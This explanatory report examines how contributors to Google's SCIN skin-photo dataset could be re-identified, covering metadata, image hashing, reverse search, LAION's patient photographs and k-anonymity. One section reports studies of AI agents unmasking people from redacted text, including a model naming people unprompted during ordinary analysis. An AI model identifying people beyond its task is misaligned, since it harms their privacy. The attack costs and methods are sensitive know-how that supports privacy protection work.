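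Named reference pictures mostly come from social networks, which shrink and recompress uploads. *Are Social Networks Watermarking Us or Are We (Unawarely) Watermarking Ourself?* (Bertini, Sharma and Montesi, 2020) reports that Instagram reduced pictures to 1,080 pixels a side and Telegram to 1,280 by 720. The sensor pattern remained usable on all 13 networks tested, but the 8,400 pictures came from only six phones. In an earlier study, *On the Usage of Sensor Pattern Noise for Picture-to-Identity Linking*, Satta and Stirparo tried to match photographs to the social network accounts of the people who took them. Scientific American reported that they could link a picture to the right camera about half the time, using 2,896 images from 15 accounts. Both studies are older than the phones on which Loison and colleagues found the standard score unreliable.

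Given these results, sensor noise is a poor tool for identifying thousands of contributors. The risk is greater when someone, such as a former partner, already suspects that a picture came from a particular person and has that person's unedited photographs.

### Photographs inside hospital files

Hospitals often store images in DICOM, a format that combines the picture with a header describing the patient and the examination. Most clinical skin photographs still come from ordinary phones and cameras, but some hospitals wrap them in DICOM to keep them in the same archive as X-rays. The header may then include the patient's name, hospital number, date of birth and sex. Caffery and colleagues describe a proposed extension for skin cancer that would add personal and family history of melanoma.

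Wrapping a JPEG photograph in a DICOM file can leave two sets of metadata, because the JPEG may keep its own EXIF block. Software that cleans only the DICOM header would remove the patient's name but leave the GPS coordinates of where the picture was taken.

The DICOM standard includes a long list of header fields that publishers should remove or replace, and both teams recommend using that list instead of drawing up a new one. Clunie and colleagues add that publishers should check the compressed picture for its own metadata and clear the 128 bytes at the start of the file, which can conceal a second header. Each image also has a unique number that somebody with access to the hospital's archive could look up. Publishers should replace these numbers consistently, so that pictures from one examination stay together.

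A DICOM file can also carry a flag for recognisable features. Hospitals mostly set it when a picture shows a face, and the planned rules for dermoscopic images extended it to fingerprints. Caffery and colleagues suggest leaving flagged pictures out of training collections. This is a sensible extra check, but it misses pictures that nobody flagged and photographs that were never stored in DICOM format.

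### A cheap safeguard that is easy to check

Removing metadata takes little computing time, and a publisher can test every file afterward with a program that lists any remaining segments, thumbnails or data after the end of the picture. An outsider who downloads the collection can repeat the test. No comparable test exists for scars or kitchen tiles visible in the photograph, so a reviewer has to decide what counts as identifying.

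Removing camera details also does little harm to research, but phone cameras reproduce colour differently, so a developer may want to know which phone model took each picture. Clunie and colleagues advise keeping details of how an image was made unless they raise the risk of re-identification too much. A publisher could follow that advice by naming only the phone models that many contributors used and leaving out serial numbers and software versions.

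No publisher has a good reason to leave metadata in a photograph, since a GPS position could lead a stranger to someone's home. But removing it doesn't change what the picture shows, including the scar on the woman's wrist and clues about her sex and age. Cleaning Google's copy also doesn't affect any other copy, such as one she has posted under her own name to ask friends what the rash might be.

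## What a reverse web search finds and what it misses

If a public copy of the photograph appeared under the woman's own name, the other safeguards would not protect her identity. Anyone could search the web with SCIN's copy, find the named one, and link her name to her symptoms and the dermatologists' opinion without recognising her forearm. Ward and colleagues therefore excluded any contribution with a near-identical public copy, whether or not a name appeared with it. This strict rule makes sense because a page without a name may still show a username, and someone may add a name later.

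### How software recognises a copy

The simplest method turns a file's exact contents into a short code, called a cryptographic hash, and looks for the same code elsewhere. LAION, a non-profit that publishes lists of links to web pictures for AI training, used this method to clean its largest list, LAION-5B. It compared the list with 16.2 million codes for known child sexual abuse material and removed 2,236 links without anybody having to open them (LAION, *Releasing Re-LAION-5B*, 2024). But changing a single pixel produces a completely different code. Most websites shrink and recompress uploaded pictures, so an exact hash would miss nearly all the copies that matter to a publisher like Google.

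A perceptual hash describes the broad pattern of light and dark instead, which usually survives shrinking and recompression. Suppose the software reduces each picture to eight grey blocks, with brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white). It writes 1 for a block brighter than the picture's average and 0 for any other. (The numbers are invented.)

| Picture | Brightness of the eight blocks | Average | Code |
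|---|---|---|---|
| SCIN's copy | 200, 190, 120, 110, 195, 130, 100, 90 | 142 | 11001000 |
| The same picture on a website, brightened and slightly cropped | 215, 205, 140, 125, 200, 165, 115, 105 | 159 | 11001100 |
| Another photograph of the same rash, from a different angle | 120, 205, 190, 100, 110, 180, 125, 90 | 140 | 01100100 |

The software then counts the positions at which two codes differ, called the Hamming distance. The website's copy differs from SCIN's by 1 bit, and the photograph from a different angle differs by 4 bits. With a threshold of 2, the software accepts the copy and rejects the other photograph. Two unrelated pictures would also differ by about 4 bits out of 8, so this measure can't distinguish the woman's other photograph from one of a stranger's arm.

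Practical hashes have 64 bits or more. If the bits of a 64-bit hash behaved like coin tosses, two unrelated pictures would come within 10 bits of each other only about once in 100 million pairs. Real pictures are less varied than that. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large collection for training image generators, reports unrelated pictures whose 64-bit hashes differed by a single bit. Pictures with large plain areas, such as close-ups of skin, are probably the most prone to this.

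*MONET* therefore added a second check with copy-detection embeddings. To build a copy detector, developers crop, recolour or rotate a picture and train a neural network to give all its versions similar embeddings, while giving other pictures different ones. A general-purpose image network instead learns what a picture shows, so it may place two different photographs of the same object close together.

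### Missed copies and wrongly removed pictures

A reverse image search with a strict matching threshold misses altered copies, and loosening the threshold lets in unrelated pictures. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) measured this trade-off for 21 image-matching methods on collections of up to 98,985 pictures. With each method's threshold set to accept only 1 in 10 million pairs of unrelated pictures, the best copy detectors found 75.5% of altered copies. DINOv2, a general-purpose network and the best method that a company could freely use, found 65.0%.

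Even 1 in 10 million is a high rate for a search of the web. If a search engine held 10 billion pictures (a round number for the arithmetic), each query would produce

10,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 1,000 false matches

and SCIN has 10,408 pictures to check. A publisher who deleted every picture with a match would have nothing left to release.

False matches also cluster among pictures that look alike. In the benchmark, most came from near-copies in a product catalogue. Skin collections have the same problem, as Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024) found in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*. They ranked pairs of dermoscopic images from HAM10000 by the similarity of their embeddings, then checked the pairs that the dataset listed as different moles. Two of the 100 most similar pairs were listed this way, and both showed the same mole.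 Of the pairs ranked 301st to 400th, 44 were listed as different moles, and only 3 of those showed the same one. Beyond the 500th, all the pairs listed as different moles did show different moles that looked alike. The team suggests that the narrow view in a dermoscopic image gives software little information for telling images apart, and the same is true of a close-up of a bare forearm.

Ordinary clinical photographs are easier to match. In Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 photographs of skin disease, Abhishek and colleagues found 1,425 pairs with a similarity above 0.95. Their reviewer confirmed 1,402 of these (98.4%) as duplicates and judged only 16 to be false matches. Lowering the threshold to 0.90 raised the number of pairs to 6,622. Another program found 19 pairs with a similarity between 0.85 and 0.90 even though one picture was a low-resolution version of the other, as often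 happens when a website shrinks an upload.

Results on scans are similar. *Dataset Collections* (2026) reports a manual check of 5,000 pairs of 3D medical scans, each consisting of a scan and its closest match from a hash search. Of the pairs within the chosen threshold, 99% were true duplicates, but so were about a quarter of the sampled pairs beyond it. Many of the missed scans had been cropped or had their brightness range cut before being added to another collection.

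In a privacy check, missing a copy is much worse than wrongly removing a picture, because a missed copy may let anyone who looks find the contributor's name, while a wrong removal only loses the dataset one picture. A publisher should therefore search loosely and have people check the results. If reviewers looked at the ten closest web matches for each of SCIN's pictures, they would make 104,080 comparisons, which would take about 145 hours at five seconds each. Redacting every picture by hand would take far more work.

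Ward and colleagues do not report which search service or threshold they used, or whether they searched before or after staff covered parts of the pictures. The order matters because a large patch changes a picture's hash and embedding. The original is the better query because it is the version a contributor would have posted. But a small hospital without its own search engine would have to upload unredacted patient photographs to an outside one.

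### Copies that remain inside skin collections

Duplicates can remain in a dataset even when its publisher has every file. Google Research's *SCIN Dataset*, the page that accompanies the download, lists 15 duplicated pictures that appear 42 times in total, so 27 files are surplus. The team kept the duplicates because the published analysis had used them.

The repeated pictures appear nearly three times each on average, perhaps because Google asked for up to three views and some people uploaded the same picture for each. The team checked for duplicates by comparing submissions with one another, which would not catch a repeat within one submission. Such repeats would be harmless, but if the copies belong to separate submissions, anyone who spots them can combine two sets of answers about one person.

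Abhishek and colleagues sorted the duplicates in Fitzpatrick17k into 2,297 groups averaging 2.18 pictures, or about 5,000 pictures in all, though reviewers did not check every pair by eye. The dataset's photographs came from two public dermatology atlases on the web, so SCIN's rule would have excluded the entire collection. The risk to patients is smaller if the atlas pages give a diagnosis but no name, though a patient or clinic could have posted the same picture elsewhere.

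Merging duplicate records can also mislead an attacker, because the labels may conflict. Of the 1,425 most similar pairs in Fitzpatrick17k, 803 had different skin-type labels and 93 had different diagnoses.

Errors also pass from one collection to the next. DermaMNIST, a version of HAM10000 shrunk to 28 pixels a side for quick experiments, inherited 18 pairs in which one mole appears under two different numbers. If a patient asked for a picture to be withdrawn and the publisher deleted it by its number, the other copy would remain, as would the copies in every derived collection.

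### Pages that a search engine does not show

A reverse image search can match only pictures that the search engine has crawled and its operator has chosen to include. It misses private accounts, closed groups, messages and most pages behind a login, which include much of social media. A stranger cannot trace the woman through a copy in one of these places, but a friend who received the picture in a message already knows whose arm it shows and can find it in SCIN by comparing it with the dataset's 10,408 files.

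A reverse image search can also miss a picture that is on a public page. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, looked for photographs of identifiable children in LAION-5B, a dataset whose links come from an automated sweep of the public web. Its researcher Hye Jung Han said the photographs were mostly "not possible to find online through a reverse image search", according to *I guess this is growing up?* (2024), a copy of a news report. This is a researcher's remark, not a measured rate, and Human Rights Watch (2024) had reviewed fewer than 6,000 pictures, less than 0.0001% of the dataset. The remark still shows that one crawler can collect pictures that another company's search does not show. An empty result is therefore weak evidence that no public copy exists.

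A reverse web search also misses pictures posted after it is run. Google collected SCIN's pictures in 2023, and no check before the release could have found one that a contributor posted online in 2025. The only safeguard against this is the advice not to post the pictures elsewhere, which contributors may forget within weeks. Google could repeat the search every year and withdraw pictures that had since appeared online, but this would protect contributors only from people who downloaded the dataset after the withdrawal.

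### The same rash in a different photograph

Suppose the woman took four pictures in her kitchen, gave three to SCIN, and posted the fourth on a public advice forum. She followed Google's advice, because she posted none of the pictures she had submitted. A reverse search would probably fail to connect the fourth picture to the other three. When Kazempourradi and colleagues tested different photographs of the same product, the methods matched them at most 0.7% of the time. That low rate is desirable in a provenance service, which is meant to find copies of a picture, not other pictures of the same thing.

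There is little reason to expect reverse web search to work better on skin photographs. Abhishek and colleagues examined the least similar pairs of HAM10000 images of the same mole and found that changes in zoom and rotation were enough to produce low similarity scores.

The forum post gives a reader another way in. Say that the woman writes that she is 34 and has had a raised, itchy rash on her forearm for four days. SCIN's form asked about all of these things. About 2,500 contributors gave their age and sex, and two thirds of them were women. Assume that a fifth of those women were in their thirties and that a quarter had the problem on an arm. (Both shares are invented, and the sum treats the answers as independent.) With 54% of complaints less than a week old, the number of matching contributions is about

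2,500 × 2/3 × 1/5 × 1/4 × 0.54 = 45

A person could look through 45 contributions in a few minutes, and the scar at the wrist would settle the matter.

Someone reading a forum post about a rash would first need a reason to think that the person who wrote it had contributed to the dataset, and most people who ask about a rash online never did. But everyone who saw Google's advertisement was searching for a skin problem on a phone. They were probably more likely than other adults to ask a forum about it, so the 1 in 50,000 chance that a random American contributed is too low for a forum user. No one has counted how many contributors also posted elsewhere.

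### Lapine's medical photographs

In September 2022 a Californian artist known as Lapine found pictures from her medical record in LAION-5B. According to Ars Technica's *Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set* (2022), a surgeon took before-and-after pictures of her face in 2013, when she had procedures to restore its contours after repeated jaw surgery. She had authorised their use only for her private record. The surgeon died in 2018, and she suspects that somebody took the pictures from his files and they then ended up online.

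Lapine had searched with a recent photograph of herself on Have I Been Trained, a website that lets people check whether their pictures are in AI training data. A near-duplicate check, such as a perceptual hash, looks for altered copies of the same picture, for example after cropping or recompression. It would not have connected her photograph with the ones from 2013, which were taken nine years earlier with a different camera, in different light and on the other side of her surgery. Fernández explains in *'Have I Been Trained?' Is a Site That Helps You Find Out* that the website returns similar pictures as well as identical ones. Lapine made the match herself when she recognised her own face among the results.

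If a hospital had wanted to publish the 2013 pictures after they leaked, a near-duplicate check with the same files could have found the leaked copies, provided that the search engine had indexed the page.

Lapine's name did not accompany the pictures, and she linked them to herself rather than being identified by a stranger. Ars Technica noted, however, that services such as PimEyes, which search the web for a face, had made it trivial to put names to faces. Covering faces, as SCIN's staff did, prevents this kind of search. For the facial cases in the African PASSION collection, a face search is a greater threat than a copy of the image on another website.

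Ars Technica found thousands of patient photographs like Lapine's in LAION-5B, and The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample* reported that searching for the name of a disease brought some up. The Decoder also reported that LAION processed removal requests only for pictures linked to details such as a name, address or telephone number. Lapine's pictures were not linked to her name, so she had little prospect of getting them removed.

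LAION withdrew the list in December 2023 after Stanford researchers reported links to child sexual abuse material. In August 2024 it released a successor, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion links, all taken from the old list. Users must state their affiliation and accept conditions before downloading it. LAION also checked its links against 399 that Human Rights Watch had reported as showing children's private information, but it describes no search for patient photographs. Links to pictures like Lapine's may well remain.

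The withdrawal also made it harder for patients to check for their own pictures. *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion* describes a public search tool that Willison built for 12 million of LAION's pictures and took offline the same month. Human Rights Watch notes that it could examine LAION's data only because the list was open, while outsiders cannot inspect the collections AI companies keep private.

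### AI agents that search for a name

A reverse web search looks for one picture, but an AI agent can read a record, guess what kind of person it describes, run a series of web searches, and compare the results with the clues in the record. Four studies from 2026 measured how well agents do this with text.

Li (*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, 2026) needed only ordinary chat models with web search and a few plain-language requests to identify some of the people in interviews that Anthropic had redacted and published. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, 2026) measured accuracy and cost. They took users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their real identities, removed the identifying details, and asked agents to recover the names. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (*From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, 2026) used the search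 histories that AOL released in 2006. Wen and Li (*AgentDoxx*, 2026) invented interviews based on public facts about real people, so that they knew every right answer.

| Study | What the agents received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 redacted interviews with scientists | 6 linked to specific scientific works |
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 stripped Hacker News profiles | 226 named correctly, 25 wrongly |
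| Lermen and colleagues | 33 redacted interviews with scientists | 9 probably named correctly, 2 wrongly |
| Ko and colleagues | 40 AOL search histories | 10 people named, with supporting evidence |
| Wen and Li | 822 invented interviews | 47% to 48% correct for the best five set-ups |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 of the redacted interviews | 43 verified matches |

The Hacker News result, 67%, is probably the least typical. Lermen and colleagues point out that people who link their forum profile to their real identity may care less about anonymity and so leave more clues. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, the agents identified between 25% and 52%. The 43 verified matches among 1,250 interviews, or 3.4%, are a better guide to what happens when someone tries to identify everyone in a released collection, although some correct matches may not have been verified.

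An agent's stated confidence also helps to show which of its answers are right. Wen and Li found that, for six of the set-ups, 18% to 45% of all answers were right, compared with 89% to 97% of the answers that the agent had marked as highly confident. An attacker could therefore ignore most wrong names without checking them. The best five set-ups included two models whose weights anyone can download, so a company's refusal to help would not stop a determined user.

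AI models sometimes identify people without being asked to. In artificial cases by Ko and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 linked the right person in 16 of 20 when the task was an ordinary analysis that did not mention identifying anyone. A researcher who asked an agent to compare SCIN cases with forum posts for a harmless reason might get a name back.

Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per profile. At that rate, an attacker could try all 5,033 of SCIN's contributions for about $5,000 to $20,000. A bulk attacker, who previously had to pay for thousands of hours of work, could afford that.

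None of these studies asked an agent to name a patient from a clinical photograph. Work on pictures has mostly concerned personal attributes. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) asked models and people to infer 12 private facts about the authors of artificial social media posts containing text and images. Every model beat the human average of 36% correct, even though the people could use search engines and AI tools. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) made similar inferences from a person's whole photo collection. *MultiPriv* (2025) comes closest to medicine. Its tasks include matching a face to one of several supplied names and drawing conclusions from pictures of medical reports. However, a medical report usually has printed details that a redacted photograph of a rash lacks.

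A SCIN record also gives an agent much less identifying information than an interview does. It doesn't include a job, employer or town, which were the clues that led to the AOL users. An agent is most likely to identify a contributor who has written about the same rash on a forum, because her account may contain years of posts of the kind that Lermen and colleagues' agents could use.

Suppose 1 in 50 contributors, or about 100 people, posted their own picture of the rash on a public forum, and an agent matched half of them to the right SCIN record. Both proportions are guesses. If the agent could then name a quarter of those accounts, the low end of the Reddit results, it would identify about 12 people. At the 3.4% rate from the interviews, it would identify about 2.

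A publisher could measure the re-identification risk instead of guessing. Before putting anything online, it could ask 500 contributors for permission to let an agent try to identify them from their redacted pictures and answers. At $4 per contributor, the test would cost $2,000.

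## Whether hiding small demographic groups works when the photograph stays visible

Anyone trying to match a SCIN record to a forum post, or to a person they know, could narrow the search with age, sex and race. Google therefore hid or merged these answers when few contributors had given the same ones. The method comes from official statistics, which don't come with photographs. In SCIN, a reader can still look for clues to the hidden answers in the photograph.

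### How a threshold works

A cell is one box in a table of counts. ResDAC's *CMS Cell Size Suppression Policy* (2024) explains that researchers who use data from Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes, may not publish a count from 1 to 10, or any figure from which a reader could work one out.

k-anonymity applies the same idea to a file with one row per person. Samarati and Sweeney, in *Protecting Privacy when Disclosing Information*, required that every released combination of quasi-identifiers match at least *k* people in the outside world. A publisher cannot check this directly, because it would need to know what is in everybody else's files. They therefore used a condition on the released file itself: every combination that appears in it must appear at least *k* times. If ten different people in the file share a combination, at least ten people in the population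 share it too.

A publisher can meet the condition through generalisation or suppression, which Sweeney (2002) defines in a companion paper, and Google used both. Generalisation replaces a value with a broader one, such as "34" with "30 to 39". Suppression leaves the value out.

Suppose that 26 women in their thirties gave their race, and that the woman with the rash is one of three Asian women among them. (The counts are invented.)

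| Age | Sex | Race | Contributors | Race shown with a threshold of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 39 | Female | White | 14 | White |
| 30 to 39 | Female | Black | 9 | Unknown |
| 30 to 39 | Female | Asian | 3 | Unknown |

The file now has 14 White women and 12 women of unknown race, and both groups pass.

A published total can undo this. Say that the publisher's paper reports 50 Black women of all ages, while the file lists only 41, all outside their thirties. The other nine must be among the 12 unknowns, which leaves

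12 − 9 = 3 Asian women.

ResDAC gives a simpler example: a table of 2,690 patients in five age groups that hides only the oldest group's count. Subtracting the other four counts from the total leaves 6. The usual remedy, complementary suppression, is to hide a second cell as well. *Vulnerability of Complementary Cell Suppression to Intruder Attack* (Cox, 2009) describes weaknesses in this method. In the invented table, a reader who knows that the 12 consist of two groups, each below 10, can tell from that alone that each has between three and nine people.

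Recovering the count does not show which three of the 12 rows belong to the Asian women. A reader of an ordinary health table would have no way to find out, but a SCIN user can try by looking at the 12 sets of pictures.

An "unknown" entry may also reveal that a value was masked. In SCIN, 2,556 contributors gave their age, 2,596 their sex and 2,648 their race. These totals are so close that mostly the same people probably answered all three questions. A record with an age and a sex but no race would then be unusual, and one likely explanation is that Google masked the race because few contributors were of that race. Masking the age and sex too would hide the record among the roughly 2,400 whose contributors gave no race.

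### SCIN's small groups

Ward and colleagues applied their threshold to "any combination of potentially identifying variables" but do not list the variables or report how many answers they masked. A copy of Google Research's table on Hugging Face has columns for age group, sex, race, body part, duration, symptoms, diagnosis and skin tone, any of which might help an acquaintance identify the person pictured.

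The rule appears to have covered only the demographic answers. Seven age bands, two sexes and the eight racial groups on SCIN's form make 112 combinations, or about 22 people in each if 2,500 contributors were evenly spread. Adding the form's 12 body parts makes 1,344 combinations with about two people in each, so a threshold of 10 would have removed nearly every answer.

If the rule did not cover body part and duration, those details can still quickly narrow a group that passes the threshold. For example, if a quarter of the 14 White women had the problem on an arm, and 54% of those had noticed it within the past week, as in SCIN as a whole, about two women would remain.

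Some groups are too small even on demographics alone. About 14 contributors were 80 or older. If two thirds were women, as in the whole dataset, there were about nine women and five men, and both groups are too small even before dividing them by race. Of about 72 contributors in their seventies, roughly 24 would be men, and eight of those would not be White.

Contributors with very dark skin are in the same position. One rater in the US and one in India rated the skin tone in each contribution on the Monk scale. The US rater put 0.64% of contributions in the three darkest shades, and the rater in India put 1.19% there. The table applies SCIN's overall proportions to these groups, and also applies the looser "less than 1.5%" that Ward and colleagues give in their text.

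| Share in the three darkest shades | Contributions | Gave demographics (about half) | Women (two thirds) | Women in the youngest age band (a third) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 75 | 38 | 25 | 8 |
| 1.19% | 60 | 30 | 20 | 7 |
| 0.64% | 32 | 16 | 11 | 4 |

Young women are the largest group in SCIN, so every other combination of age and sex among these contributors is probably smaller still. If Google's rule covered skin tone, it would have masked an answer for nearly all of them. If it did not, anyone can filter the file by tone, age and sex and narrow it to a few records.

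### Ways around k-anonymity

A group can pass the threshold and still reveal something about everyone in it. *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) illustrates the method with a table of 11 patients in five groups of two or three. In two of the groups, everyone has the same medical problem. One of these two groups consists of two Black women born in 1965, both with hypertension. Someone who knows that a neighbour is one of them learns her diagnosis without working out which row is hers.

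A larger *k* makes it much less likely that everyone in a group has the same condition. If 40% of contributors have a certain kind of rash, two people chosen at random will both have it 16% of the time, while ten will all have it about once in 10,000. SCIN's threshold therefore gives fairly good protection here, though the ten are not a random sample if a condition mainly affects one group.

The definition also depends on the publisher knowing which facts outsiders might hold. Samarati and Sweeney acknowledge that pharmacy records, membership lists and similar sources are too numerous to account for in advance. Sweeney adds that contracts and laws have to cover the risks that the method cannot. Some facts that outsiders know and the photograph shows, such as the scar, are not recorded in any column.

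Sweeney also describes how two releases that each satisfy k-anonymity can reveal the original data together. In her example a hospital publishes the same patients twice, blurring different details each time. Only one patient in each release has hypertension and is a woman or of unstated sex, so a reader can join the two rows:

| | Race | Birth | Sex | ZIP code | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
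| First release | "Person" | 1965 | Female | 0213* | Hypertension |
| Second release | White | 1960 to 1969 | "Human" | 02139 | Hypertension |
| Joined | White | 1965 | Female | 02139 | Hypertension |

The joined row is unique, although every combination of quasi-identifiers appeared at least twice in each release. If the two releases list their rows in the same order, a reader can match them by position. Shuffling the rows prevents that, but preventing the join requires generalizing values consistently across releases. Sweeney's solution is to base each later release on the first, so that no value becomes more specific.

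Photographs make this attack much easier because the same picture links a person's records across releases. If Google published a second version of SCIN with narrower age bands but less detail on race, anyone could match the pictures and combine the narrower age bands with the original detail on race. The same applies if a research group republishes a subset with extra labels.

Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, showed that k-anonymity can fail with a single release. He used LinkedIn profiles to name three students in a k-anonymised dataset from the online course provider edX. He also proved that publishers who blur data only as much as they must can reveal some of the hidden detail by doing so. SCIN's "unknown" is a mild version of this, since it suggests that the true answer was rare.

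### Unique in the dataset, common in the country

The best-known argument for hiding demographics is that a few facts can single a person out. Sweeney estimated from 1990 census data that 87% of Americans were probably unique on their five-digit ZIP code, sex and date of birth. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) put the figure at 63%. Samarati and Sweeney report that in one city's voter list, which cost twenty dollars, 12% of the 54,805 voters had a unique date of birth and 69% had a unique combination of date of birth and ZIP code.

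Sweeney used the Cambridge voter list to find the medical record of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, in data on about 135,000 state employees and their families. Six voters had his date of birth, three of them were men, and he was the only one of the three in his ZIP code.

These figures are a poor guide to the risk in SCIN, which gives no ZIP code and replaces about 3,650 possible birth dates with one ten-year band. America has roughly 22 million women in their thirties, more than a million of them Asian. The woman with the rash may be one of three such women in the dataset, but a stranger trying to identify her from her demographic details would have more than a million candidates. A record that is unique in a sample can therefore still match many people in the population.

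Sweeney makes the same distinction. She calls protection measured against the outside population k-map, and k-anonymity is the special case in which the publisher enforces *k* within the release. K-anonymity is stricter and easier to check, but it hides more than necessary when attackers do not know who took part.

People become easier to re-identify as more facts about them are known. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, calculated that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset, however incomplete. SCIN has only a few demographic columns, and no public register lists people's rashes, but its more widely framed photographs may reveal many more facts than its table contains.

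The reply also does not help against an acquaintance who knows that the woman took part. Her sister, for example, would have only three records to check, whatever the size of the population. If race were masked, the sister would still have only the 12 women of unknown race to check. At two pictures per woman and five seconds per picture, masking race would lengthen her search from half a minute to two minutes.

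Hiding age and sex as well would give more protection. The sister could still filter by body part and duration. If a quarter of SCIN's contributors had the problem on an arm and everyone had answered both questions, she would be left with about 680 contributions. Looking through their roughly 1,400 pictures would take two hours, which would put off someone who was just curious, but probably not a former partner with a grudge.

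### Reading the hidden answer from the picture

A photograph can still give clues to a person's sex or age after the publisher deletes those values, because it may show a beard, a breast, grey hair or wrinkled hands. The diagnosis can also give clues to demographic group. Melasma mostly affects women, and acne keloidalis, which causes scarring bumps on the back of the neck, mostly affects Black men. Both are on the list of conditions that Google used to write its search phrases.

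Google also publishes skin tone ratings made from the photographs. Dermatologists estimated each contributor's Fitzpatrick type, and the two other raters estimated the Monk shade. Masking a contributor's race hides little if her skin is still rated at one of the darkest shades. The model that Gröger and colleagues trained, described earlier, shows that software can estimate skin type where no rater has.

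Skin tone is a rough guide to race, however, and people disagree about the tone. The American rater put 4% of contributions in the lightest Monk shade, while the Indian rater, looking at the same pictures, put 10% there. Of the contributors who described how their skin reacts to the sun, 6.6% chose the answer for type VI, the darkest type, but dermatologists gave that type to only 0.6% of the contributions they rated. Part of the gap may arise because contributors were asked about burning and tanning rather than colour.

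Some medical images reveal demographics that no doctor can see in them. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, used retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. Their network predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 and age to within about 3.3 years on average.

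These accuracies, like the matching results for scans, probably do not apply to a phone picture of a forearm. But they show that a publisher cannot find out what a picture reveals by asking reviewers to look at it.

A model with high overall accuracy may also be poor at finding the small groups that suppression is meant to hide. Suppose it recognises 90% of people in a group that makes up 1% of contributors, and wrongly includes 5% of everyone else. Among 10,000 people it would flag 90 members of the group and 495 others, so only about 15% of those flagged would belong to the group. An attacker who used the model to restore the race column in a whole dataset would get the least reliable results for the rarest values. An acquaintance trying to find the woman's record does not need the model, because she already knows the woman's race.

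An attacker may not need to predict a person's hidden demographics if the same person appears in another collection that kept them. Sharma and colleagues tested this with brain scans. Using standard, freely available software and training no model, they matched scans of the same person almost perfectly across datasets, even when the scanners differed or the patient's memory was declining. In one test, the pairs came from 227 participants in an Alzheimer's study, and some had been scanned several years apart. Blanking age or race in one release would not protect these participants if another release contained both. Matching two photographs of a rash would be much harder.

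### What suppression costs the people it is meant to protect

Suppression most affects the groups that open collections set out to include. Rao presents SCIN's range of skin types as an advantage over similar collections from clinics. Ward and colleagues hope its data on self-reported race will help research on fairness, since dermatology datasets rarely include it. But contributors from rare groups are the most likely to have their race masked.

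A model's average accuracy can hide poor results for one group. Google Research's *Consensus and subjectivity of skin tone annotation for ML fairness* recommends testing models across the full range of skin tones and at the intersections of identities. It cites the 2018 Gender Shades study, in which computer vision systems did particularly badly on women with darker skin. Such a test has to cross skin tone with sex, which produces the small groups that suppression hides.

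One defence of suppression is that a group of fewer than 10 people is almost useless for testing a model. If a model diagnoses seven of nine people correctly, its accuracy is 78%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 97%, which is too wide to tell an excellent model from a bad one.

Masking race is a more serious loss when researchers want to combine small cells. Suppose 60 contributors of one race are spread across eight combinations of age and sex, with seven or eight people in each. If race is masked in every cell, researchers cannot analyze any of the 60 by race. With race visible, an accuracy of 78% across all 60 would have a confidence interval of about 66% to 88%, narrow enough to reveal a large gap between groups.

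The publisher could mask age for these 60 people and keep race. There would then be perhaps 40 women and 20 men of that race, and both groups would pass the threshold. The choice of which answer to hide therefore matters as much as the threshold, and Ward and colleagues do not say how they made it. For a dataset meant to support fairness research, age is usually the better answer to hide.

Selective masking can also distort results measured on the remaining labels. The minority contributors whose race labels remain after SCIN applies its threshold will tend to be young women, so a model could score well on "Black contributors" without anyone having tested it on older Black men. Developers may not notice, because the race column still has plenty of entries.

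### Coarser groups, summary tables and restricted files

Merging categories loses less information than deleting answers. In ResDAC's example, the publisher combines six patients aged 85 or over with 94 aged 80 to 84, and keeps all 100 in the table. *Statistical Masking*, guidance from California's health agency, CalHHS, says publishers can often replace counties with regions and still give users what they need. Merging works well for ages and places because neighbouring categories can be combined, but racial categories have no natural neighbours. If Pacific Islanders, Native Americans and people of Middle Eastern origin are merged into "other", the group passes the threshold, but a developer can't learn anything from it about any of the three.

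Publishers of other skin collections mostly avoid the question by leaving race out. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* (Mendi, Kose and colleagues, 2024) reports that HAM10000 and a Barcelona collection of 19,424 images give age and sex, while PH2, the small Portuguese collection, gives no patient details. The Asan collection from South Korea does record race, but more than 99% of it represents people of Asian descent, so the race column is almost useless for studying fairness and singles out the fewer than 1% who differ.

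A publisher can also replace race with skin tone, which the picture already shows. ISIC Archive's *MSKCC Skin Tone Labeling Dataset* contains 4,879 dermoscopic images with several measures of skin tone, including readings from a colorimeter, a device held against the skin. Publishing these readings adds little risk, because anyone with the image could estimate the tone. The readings are also more consistent than the opinions of two raters. But tone cannot replace race in every test, since race may also affect how soon people reach a doctor and what their disease looks like by then.

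Summary tables keep individual answers private. Google could publish the number of contributors in each group, or offer to run other teams' models on the full data and report accuracy by race and age. Developers could then test their models for fairness without seeing anyone's row, though they could not check individual errors. Google would still need to prevent readers from working out hidden counts by subtracting the published ones from a total. ResDAC warns that percentages can also reveal counts. If a table shows that 4% of 200 diabetic patients have advanced cancer, readers can calculate that eight do.

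Swapping answers between similar records also preserves totals, and Samarati and Sweeney mention it among the older statistical methods. It would work badly with photographs, because a reader who saw the label "White" beside a picture of a dark brown arm would know that somebody had changed the record, and a model trained on it would learn from a false label.

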